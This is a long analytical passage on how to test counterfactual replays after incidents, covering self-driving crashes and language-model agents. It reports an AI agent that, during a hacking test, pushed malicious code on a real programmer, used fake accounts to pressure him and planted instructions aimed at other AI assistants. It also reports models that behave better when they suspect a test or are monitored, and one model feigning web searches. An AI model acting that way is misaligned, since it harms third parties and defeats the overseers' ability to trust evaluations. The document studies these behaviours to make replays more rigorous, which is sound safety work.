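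The docket version is more favorable to Uber's claim, and the timing is consistent with it. Radar and lidar had both detected the woman by 5.2 seconds before impact, and Uber said the new software classified her at 4.5 seconds. Detection, classification and the decision to brake all came before the patched car would have left the recorded path, so an open-loop replay of the raw data would have been enough to test them.

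The docket report lists three members of the group responsible for it: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and an adviser from Volvo. Its account of the replay stops at the moment of braking. The final report adds that the new system would have "prevented the crash". Neither report mentions a replay of the original software or any repeat runs.

The board gave the replay some weight, but not much. In its analysis, it cited Uber's simulation along with Volvo's simulation and two sets of physical tests, and wrote that some of the changes "could have directly affected the outcome of the Tempe crash". In its formal finding on layers of protection, the board wrote that changes "such as" making Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available reduced the risks of testing. It did not mention the new Uber software there or say that anything would have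 prevented the crash.

The board did not explain why it singled out Volvo's systems, but outside tests supported them. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, had driven the same model of Volvo at the Tempe car's speed toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, had found that a related Volvo with the same generation of braking technology could avoid an adult pedestrian at up to 37 mph. The NTSB cites no such test of Uber's software.

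### How much error the Tempe result could absorb

An investigator who doesn't know how accurate Uber's simulator was can still ask how wrong it would have to be for the car to hit the woman anyway. The car was about 243 feet (74 meters) away 3.9 seconds before impact and moving at 44.8 mph (20 m/s), so it was about 76 meters away at 4 seconds.

Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², the car needs about 29 meters to stop, which leaves 47 meters. At 20 m/s it covers that distance in about 2.4 seconds, so the new software could have started braking that much later than Uber reported and still stopped in time.

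Braking takes time to build up, though. Uber's original software could increase braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². After the crash, Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s² each second, which cuts the build-up to 0.35 seconds. If braking builds evenly over T seconds, the stopping distance from speed v is about vT/2 longer than if full braking began immediately.

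| Braking from 44.8 mph | Distance to stop | Further delay the result survives |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² at once | 29 m | 2.4 s |
| 7 m/s², new build-up limit | 32 m | 2.2 s |
| 7 m/s², old build-up limit | 42 m | 1.7 s |
| Half as hard, 3.5 m/s² at once | 57 m | 0.9 s |

Under the second assumption, the most realistic, the car had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before the original impact. The original software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before it. So the new software only had to detect the danger about 0.6 seconds sooner and brake without the one-second pause Uber had built into the old version. That is far less than the improvement Uber reported.

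This margin also covers most of the uncertainty about how the pedestrian would have reacted, because a car that stops well short of her path misses her whatever she does. Ordinary errors in tire grip or brake delay don't change the result either. But the margin can't cover a failure to recognize her at all. On the indoor track, the simulator showed no failures where half of the real runs failed, and no allowance for delay corrects that. Uber's claim is therefore strong if the replay used the raw sensor data and considerably weaker if it used a simulated pedestrian.

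Volvo's simulation of the same crash had far less room for error. Volvo estimated that its automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was then about 26 meters from the point of impact. If it braked at 7 m/s², it would have reached that point at about 8 mph, or about 20 mph if braking started 0.3 seconds later. At 9 m/s², roughly what police thought the car could achieve on that road, it would have stopped 5 meters short with the earlier start and right at the point of impact with the later one.

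A delay of a few tenths of a second, or a moderate difference in braking force, therefore determines whether Volvo's system stops the car. The simulated car missed her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk out of the way. This result depends on Volvo's assumption that she would keep walking at a steady pace in a straight line.

One published number is also hard to reconcile with the others. In the three variations of Volvo's simulation where the car hit the pedestrian, the impact speed was below 10 mph. But NTSB also wrote that the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. The car was going about 44 mph when the braking would have started, which leaves about 16 mph. With so small a margin, an investigator needs to know which figure the simulation used. Thatcham's track test is more informative here than more simulated runs because it used real brakes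 and sensors.

### Rules for simulators

When Uber ran its replay, no US rule set a standard for it. The NTSB noted in 2019 that NHTSA had neither set safety standards for automated driving systems nor proposed procedures for testing them.

European and United Nations rules cover simulation in more detail. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has issued guidelines for a "multi-pillar" method of assessing automated driving. The method combines simulation with track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring of vehicles in service, so that no approval depends on simulation alone. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests to show that its simulation tools are credible. The manufacturer must describe what the tools are for and what they assume,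 check that the software computes its models correctly, compare the results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

These checks would help with a replay, but authorities use them to decide whether to approve a type of vehicle, usually from results over many scenarios. Neither set of rules includes a procedure for rerunning one recorded crash. If a manufacturer validated its simulator thoroughly on cars cutting in during daylight, the authority would still learn little about how well the simulator represents a woman pushing a bicycle at night. A low average error also wouldn't settle a case like Volvo's, in which 0.3 seconds changes the outcome.

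An investigator can still adapt the method to a single incident by comparing the simulator with physical tests close to that incident, and then comparing the simulator's error with the margin in the replay. Suppose track tests show that a simulator predicts the start of braking to within 0.3 seconds. That would be more than accurate enough to check Uber's claim about when its car would have stopped, but too imprecise to check Volvo's.

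### Whether a human driver would have done worse

After a crash, developers sometimes make a different counterfactual claim, about what a human driver would have done in place of the software. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old who had run into the road between stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In a passage quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026), the company added that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its "peer-reviewed model".

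Because this comparison does not involve a patched version, it is not evidence that any change to Waymo's software would have prevented the collision, though it may be relevant to whether robotaxis are safer than people. A car with a serious fault could pass it by doing better than the modeled human.

The comparison also depends on a difference of about 0.3 seconds in when the drivers start braking, if both brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph. That delay accounts for the whole difference between hitting the child at 14 mph and at 6 mph. Changing the modeled human's reaction time by a tenth of a second changes the impact speed by about 2 mph. Peer review of the model in general doesn't establish that it is accurate to a tenth of a second for this street.

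The phrase "in this same situation" also matters, because it means the human is driving at 17 mph when the child appears. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the collision about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone, where the limit rose to 25. That report is preliminary and doesn't mention Waymo's comparison or name a cause. When NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation, it noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might well have been going slower. With the same reaction time and braking, and the child appearing at the same distance, a human driving at 12 mph would have stopped before reaching her, as long as the reaction time was above about a third of a second, which it is for practically every driver.

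According to Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit her. For the same braking force, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6², or 253, for slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 15², or 225, for stopping from 15 mph. So if the car had still been doing 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same spot, it would have stopped before the point where it hit her. She could still have run into the stopped car, but a rule that kept the car at the school-zone speed a little longer might have prevented the collision, which a comparison with a human driving at 17 mph could not show.

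## Replaying the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts mostly on software, so its runs should be easier to replay than a self-driving car's, because engineers can copy a disk but not a dark street with a pedestrian on it. If the copy is complete, the patched agent gets real responses to whatever it does, and nobody has to model how the world would have reacted. In practice, engineers can easily miss part of what they need to copy, and some of it belongs to other people.

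An agent works in a loop. The model reads a text containing its instructions and what has happened so far, then writes a command. A program called a harness runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing the next command. To restart a run at its 200th command, engineers need the text the model read before writing that command, and an environment in which any command would have the same effect as it would have had at that point in the original run.

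### What a restart has to restore

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish between the environment (files, databases and services), the state of the running programs (such as open connections and the programs' position in a stream of random numbers) and the history (the text the agent has seen). An investigator also needs the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, its sampling settings and any safety filters around it.

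The history is easy to save, but a replay can easily use the wrong version of it. Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once, so the harness periodically replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. After compaction, the agent no longer has the details the summary left out. If engineers restart it with the full transcript, they give it information it lacked at the time.

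Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another problem. Suppose an agent made an early mistake that damaged some files, and engineers correct the mistake in the transcript but leave the files damaged. The agent then reads a history that could not have produced the files it finds. To test a fix that would have prevented the mistake, engineers have to restart the run from before the mistake or repair both the transcript and the files.

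Engineers can restore an agent's environment from a saved snapshot, or start fresh and rerun the recorded commands. Rerunning is simpler, but it works only if every command has the same effect the second time. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Min and colleagues rebuilt an agent's environment this way at 590 points and checked their work with a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. But they hashed the list of commands, not the state the commands produced, so the check could not have caught the same commands producing a different state. Restoring a snapshot can also fail without warning. In one of their own tests, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using an old version in memory and reported no error.

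An agent's actions on the open internet are the hardest part of a run to restore. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The agent's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. It submitted malicious code to a real programmer's project, created fake accounts to press the programmer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. AISI was testing it without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so a replay with those safeguards on would test a different system.

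Nobody could responsibly rerun that attack against the same programmer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) condensed the transcript, up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, into a compaction summary. They edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the response to each command using information in the original transcripts. Because this method restores a shortened history and simulates the whole environment, it is closer to the closed-loop driving replays than to copying a disk.

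### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how far a restored snapshot can be trusted when engineers control the entire environment. They used AgentCE-Bench, a set of tool-using tasks, and had a fixed script choose the commands, so no language model took part. They restored each snapshot five times and compared hashes. With random tool failures switched off, all 144 checks passed, covering 108 different states. When the researchers deliberately changed a single item in a snapshot, the hash revealed the change in all 45 cases.

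They then made tool calls fail at random, as real services sometimes do, at a rate of 5% or 20%. They restarted from 24 states and compared what happened after each restart with what had happened in the live run.

| How the run was restarted | States that differed from the live run, 5% failures | States that differed, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the beginning with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
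| Recorded commands rerun up to the restart point | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot and position in the random stream restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A seed is the number that starts a random sequence, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The snapshot recorded the files and messages but not how far along the sequence the run had got, so a restored run with the same seed starts again from the first number. If the live run had drawn 30 numbers by the time of the snapshot, the 31st would have decided whether its next tool call failed, but the restored run would use the first. Using the right seed therefore barely helped, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured differences in 38% and 83% of states, compared with the 45% and 84% or so that they calculate unrelated random sequences would have produced.

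The five restored copies of each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states because they all had the same incorrect starting point. A developer that restores a snapshot several times and gets the same result each time could therefore wrongly conclude that its replay is faithful. To detect the error, engineers have to compare the restored run with the live run or with one rebuilt from the beginning.

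Pakhomov and Nijkamp added two of the comparisons after seeing early results, including the one in which the five copies agreed. They disclose this, and they could find and repair the cause, so the late additions hardly weaken the result. The result's implications for an incident are less certain. The final grade on the task did not change in any condition, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A developer that checked only the final grade would have seen no problem, and would have been right about the grade on these tasks.

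A language model doesn't always retry after an error. It might conclude from the message that the approved route is closed and look for another. OpenAI's researchers say in their work on replays, described below, that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. If an agent went looking for someone else's password after a login failed, a replay in which the login succeeds would omit the failure that triggered the incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether errors of this kind change what a model does. They also point out that although restoring the random stream made the replay of this script exact, this does not prove that the snapshot now contains everything.

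### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behavior by rerunning it should publish a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separately executed reference run, with a fixed procedure choosing the commands. They named several existing methods that restart agents partway through a run, and no such rate had been reported for any of them. Many other explanations of agent failures come from a person or a model reading the finished transcript and naming a cause, but a reader can't tell from a transcript whether something caused the failure or only happened alongside it. A developer that reruns the incident therefore offers better evidence than one that only reads the log.

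The kind of agreement an investigator should ask for depends on the claim. Two runs agree *exactly* if they are bit-for-bit identical when given the same random numbers. A claim about what one particular run would have done needs exact agreement. Two runs agree *in distribution* if each outcome is as likely in one as in the other when they draw fresh random numbers. This is enough for a claim such as "the patched version would have had a 95% chance of avoiding the incident", but engineers need many runs to establish this agreement, and they should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept.

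AISI's figures show how loosely a replay can match live runs in distribution. If Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 live runs, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, so replays of the same exercise with misbehavior rates of 15% and 30% would both be consistent with the live runs. A single incident with no repeats provides only one failure in one run, which rules out very few underlying rates.

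Only the original version can be used to check that a replay has restored the restart point correctly, because the patched version has no live run to match. A sensible procedure is therefore to replay the original version from the restart point and confirm that it matches the live run exactly, then run the patched version many times from the same point and report how often it fails.

### Why a hosted model may not repeat itself

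Exact agreement also requires the model to give the same output for the same input. Models that a company runs on its own servers for customers often don't, partly because the software normally picks each token at random by design. A user can make the software always pick the most probable token by setting the "temperature" to zero, but even then the text may differ between runs.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In a common 16-bit number format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048. Adding 1 to 2048 twice gives 2048, while adding the two 1s first gives 2050. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches. The size of the batch and the type of chip can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This usually makes no visible difference, but if two tokens are almost equally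 probable, rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards then follows a different word. An agent may choose tens of thousands of tokens in a run, so it has many chances to reach a near tie.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with identical seeds at temperature 1. None of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched, and so did both complete runs. The hosted sample is tiny, and they could not rule out that the provider had silently ignored the seed. Still, an investigator who has access only to a developer's public service should not expect exact replay, though a developer that controls its own servers may be able to provide it.

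### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Even when replays don't repeat a run exactly, a developer can test whether they correctly predict how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large-scale test of this kind that the company ran, and a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives more detail. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new, unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tools or helping with violence, and the resulting rates served as forecasts. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates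 with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 6.7. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before.

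These 13 cases make the method look slightly better than it is, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20, and the usual test did so in 16. Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, after its release, but fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The data did not support their registered main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat assuming every rate stays the same.

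The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. This works much like a certificate of agreement in distribution, because any difference must come from the replay, not from new users or a new model. Most of the largest errors remained. If the replay conditions had matched real use perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves customers.

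A developer that replays an incident uses the text that preceded it, which avoids the error that comes from changing users. The replay conditions can still introduce errors, and they caused the worst misses here. A model's name also isn't enough to identify the system, so a faithful replay needs the standing instructions from the day of the incident. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, while OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions.

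### Making up the tools' responses

Most of the study concerned chats, in which the new model wrote only one reply. To study agents, Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 internal runs in which GPT-5.4 had helped OpenAI staff write software and replayed them with GPT-5.5. A language model simulated the tools' responses, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the harms they wanted to forecast.

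The simulating model had several aids. It could look at the original run, so that it could give an identical command an identical response. It could run commands on a copy of the code from the time of that run, and search a database of past commands and their responses. It also had read-only access to network services. Another model then saw pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

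This is impressive for an ordinary coding task. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned both over eight rounds, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed. A convincing response can also be wrong. If an agent tries a stolen password, "access granted" and "access denied" both look realistic, and an investigator needs to know which one the real server would have sent.

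Williams and colleagues note that the record of the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. A patched agent that avoids an incident takes such a path, so the simulator has to invent more of its responses at the point where the replay most needs the record. Small error rates also add up over a long run. If each simulated response independently has a 99% chance of being right, a run of 200 responses has only about a 13% chance of containing no errors.

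### Why good forecasts do not validate one replay

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues, with some 700,000 conversations to search, could be confident of noticing a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred at least about once in 35,000 replies. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

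A replay of a known incident doesn't have to find the rare situation, because the log supplies it, so the floor is not in itself an objection to the replay. But the floor does mean that the forecasts have never been tested on such situations. OpenAI has shown that its replays usually come within a small factor of the truth for behavior that turns up regularly in ordinary conversations, but that doesn't show how accurate they are in a situation that arises once in millions.

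Errors can also cancel out in forecasts of rates. A simulation can get the rate exactly right even if the conversations that go wrong in it are not the ones that go wrong in reality. An incident replay covers only one conversation, so errors can't cancel out across conversations.

A developer with a record like OpenAI's still deserves more trust than one without it. The record shows that the company can build realistic replays and that it has checked them against what happened later, which Cruise never showed for its recall claims. But for a particular incident, the investigator needs evidence that the replay is accurate from that incident's starting point, with the same tools and over the same number of steps.

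### When a model suspects a replay

Unlike a car's software, a language model might behave better because it is in a simulator. If a model has learned in training that certain behavior gets a bad score, it may avoid that behavior mainly in situations that look like tests. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

An agent that suspects a test could do much less harm in replays than in live use. Suppose a patched agent does something harmful in 20% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 5% of live runs but 90% of replays, it will do harm in about 19% of live runs but only about 4% of replays. Replaying the original version too doesn't correct for this if the original was less suspicious. The original would fail again, the patched version would mostly pass, and the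 fix would seem to have worked.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they replayed the AISI incident. Mythos 5 attacked the programmer again in every sample, even after they made 16 edits to its summary to suggest or state that the programmer was a real person outside the exercise. When they also added a section to tell it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They put other models in the same situation, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked. A developer could easily present this as proof that the newer model would have avoided the incident.

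But Opus 5.5 also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They saw the same pattern in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of samples, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the drop.

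An investigator also cannot avoid the problem by asking the model what it would do. In the incident replays, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a replay than it would in real use, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack them thinking that nobody will be hurt. In 89% of the 100-scenario runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' responses were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the incident replays because they would not have known how to interpret its behavior there.

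OpenAI's results on test awareness are much more reassuring. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or as a test. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional tests. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and found them in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

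Those were ordinary chats, with real users' messages and one new reply, so the replay contained almost nothing artificial for the model to detect. A replay of an agent incident, however, may contain dozens of invented tool responses. The situation may also look like a test, because an accessible password is the kind of thing a tester would plant.

GPT-5.2 is also an old model now. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the researchers also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on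 whether someone is monitoring them. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, since OpenAI measured an older model in everyday chats and AISI tested newer ones before release. AISI's findings are more relevant to a replay of a recent agent's incident.

There is less evidence about how much test awareness changes a model's behavior than about how common it is. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Adding the sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but investigators need this kind of measurement. Anthropic reported that test awareness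 had shaped a choice by its Mythos 5.2 model in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

A developer can run peralice's comparison on its own replay with little effort. If telling the patched version that it is in a test makes it behave much better, its behavior depends on what it believes about its situation. A replay in which it avoids the incident is then weak evidence unless the developer can show that the model believed the replay was real. If telling it makes no difference, the result is less informative, because the model may have already guessed that it was in a test.

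An investigator can also count only the runs in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. Suppose the patched version passes all 100 replays but mentions a possible test in 80 of them. Its failure rate is probably below 3% if all 100 runs count, but it could be as high as 14% if only the other 20 do. This method also assumes that a model writes down its suspicions. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model it had tested got beyond about 6 minutes. A model that can reason that much without writing can probably also work out that it is in a replay without mentioning it.

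## Controls that show the fix made the difference

A patched version may pass a replay only because the replay doesn't reproduce whatever made the system fail. Engineers can check for this with a *control replay', in which they run the original version from the same point and by the same method. If the original version also passes, the patched version's success is no evidence that the fix worked.

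### When the original version no longer fails

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) ran such controls on mistakes by AI coding agents. The independent researcher had listed 118 mistakes, nearly all from six weeks of daily use of one collection of personal files, along with any fix that followed. For five of the mistakes, the researcher made two copies of the files as they stood just before the fix and added only the fix to one. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 then did the original task three times in each copy.

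| Past mistake | Fix | Runs with the mistake, no fix | Runs with the mistake, fix added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documentation | Automatic check before changes are saved | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before changes are saved | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
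| Wiping unsaved notes with a reset command | Guard that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The last column shows 11 finished runs with the fixes in place and no mistakes. Only the two runs on outdated counts are evidence that a fix made a difference, because the agent didn't make the other mistakes without the fixes either.

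Those two runs are also better evidence than their number suggests, because they show the fix working. The check rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the lines that were wrong, and the agent corrected them. In the task with the reset command, the agent backed up the notes and never tried the command, so the guard had nothing to block. An investigator should therefore ask what the fix did during the replay, because a replay doesn't test a guard that never had to act, even if the run ended well.

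Hassanzadeh Aliabadi can't be sure why three of the mistakes disappeared. Sonnet 5.5 may be too good to make them, or the reconstructed instructions may have lost some detail that had triggered them. The original mistakes also involved other models, so the first column isn't a true control replay of the original version. It shows whether today's model still needs the fix, which helps someone deciding which rules to delete. An investigator wants to know whether the fix would have stopped the system that failed, and the answer to that can be different. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, used the forbidden dash in one of three letters without the check. It also overestimated task times in two of three runs without the written rule and in two of three with it, so that rule may never have worked. If a developer replaces the model and adds a guard at the same time, it should replay each change separately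 before crediting either.

The fifth task shows how a replay can go wrong unnoticed. The agent read the real date from the computer's clock, which made the deadlines in the old files look imminent. Its rules required it to put off inessential work when a deadline was close, so it declined the task. A careless investigator would count those runs as free of the mistake. Investigators should also check how many runs finished the task, because a patched version that refuses more often will also cause fewer incidents.

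A run that avoids the original failure may still go wrong in some other way. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 536 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together on web tasks. Simply rerunning the tasks reproduced the same failure in 68% of runs, but turned at most 6.9% of the failures into successes, even with three attempts at each. Most of the runs that avoided the original failure must therefore have failed in a different way. Showing that the incident did not recur is a much weaker result than showing that the system did the task properly, and developers should report both.

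Luan and colleagues also fed the agents their recorded inputs up to a chosen point, then let them run freely. The same failure came back in 81% of runs, but only 52% of the failures came back in all three runs, compared with 41% for plain reruns. A single control replay can therefore mislead in either direction, and the original version needs as many runs as the patched one.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

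If the original version sometimes recovers by itself, engineers can measure how often and subtract that rate from the patched version's success rate. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this subtraction to test how well AI models diagnose failures. In the test, an agent does office work for a simulated online retailer, such as refunding customers for late deliveries, and fails. A second model reads the record of the run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. Five times, the software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue alone.

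The software then does the same thing five more times with the agent's own original action in place of the replacement. This is the placebo. It captures everything about being restarted that has nothing to do with the repair, including the agent's luck on a second try. The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is:

causal repair = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action, aₜ is the agent's original action, and k = 5 is the number of continuations. Yⱼ is 1 if the agent completes the task in continuation j and 0 otherwise. If the agent succeeds in all five runs after the repair and in one of five after the placebo, the score is 1.0 − 0.2, or 80 points.

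Canale and Soulis selected failures that an agent would reliably repeat. Of 792 first attempts at the tasks, 124 ended in a clean failure, and in 78 of those cases the agent failed at least two of three independent attempts. They restarted each of these 78 failed runs five times from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and kept the 62 in which the agent recovered at most once.

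Repairs by Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, led to success 55.8% of the time. The placebo accounted for only 4.5 points of that, which left a score of +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). But when Canale and Soulis restarted the same runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. A developer who restarted the runs that way with a useless fix could have reported that the fix prevented more than a quarter of the failures.

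From the first irreversible action, the same agents had recovered only 3.5% of the time. Part of this gap comes from selection, since the researchers kept the failed runs that had done badly from that point. Still, the original version's failure rate depends on where the replay starts, so a control has to start at the same point as the patched version.

A placebo can also show that a fix does harm. In one case, a model proposed changing the amount of a refund, and the agent then failed all five times, though it had recovered in three of the five placebo runs. The change may have made things worse, but with so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about 8% of the time. Without the placebo runs, the change would have appeared to have no effect.

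ReplayRCA tests repairs to a single action, whereas a deployed fix, such as a retrained model or a new rule, can change what the agent does at every step and must work without advance information about where the mistake will be. The diagnosing models were also told that the run had failed. When GPT-6.1 Sol instead monitored the same 62 runs as they unfolded, with one chance to intervene and no information about how they would end, its score fell from +45.2 to +30.6. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two roles, so hindsight doesn't always inflate the score, but a developer can't assume that a correction that works in a replay will also work live.

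Engineers can easily apply the same subtraction to a deployed fix. The placebo is the original version, stopped and restarted by the same machinery. If the fix is a new sentence in a model's instructions, they could also add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the original version, since any change to the text may change what the model writes next.

Selecting stable failures is a bigger obstacle. Canale and Soulis tried to collect more of them from a stronger agent, which passed 92% of its tasks. They found only three failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three attempts. When they restarted those, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so they had to discard all three. Many real incidents probably resemble the discarded cases, because testing would have caught a system that failed reliably. For such an incident, a control replay of a few runs will often pass,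 and the developer will need many more runs to learn anything.

### How many runs are enough

If a version fails with probability p on each run, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of n clean runs. After three clean runs, the failure rate could be as high as 63%. The bound falls to 45% after five clean runs and 1% after 300. For large n, it is close to 3/n.

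Showing that a fix has some effect takes far fewer runs if the original version fails every time. For the outdated counts, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had three failures in three runs without the fix and none in two runs with it. Three failures can be distributed among five runs in ten ways, and only one puts them all in the runs without the fix. If the fix had no effect, chance would therefore produce this result 10% of the time. With five failures in five runs without the fix and none in five with it, the probability would be 1 in 252.

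Engineers need many more runs when the original version fails only occasionally. If it fails 10% of the time, they need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To distinguish the two versions, they need about five failures of the original and none in an equal number of patched runs. If the fix were useless, all five failures would fall on the original's side by chance about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Getting five failures takes about 50 runs of each version at a 10% failure rate, and about 5,000 at one failure per 1,000 runs.

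Hundreds of runs are affordable for many software agents. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 300 would have cost about $35. Runs that last for hours or involve hundreds of agents cost much more, but a developer that reports only three should say that it could not afford more.

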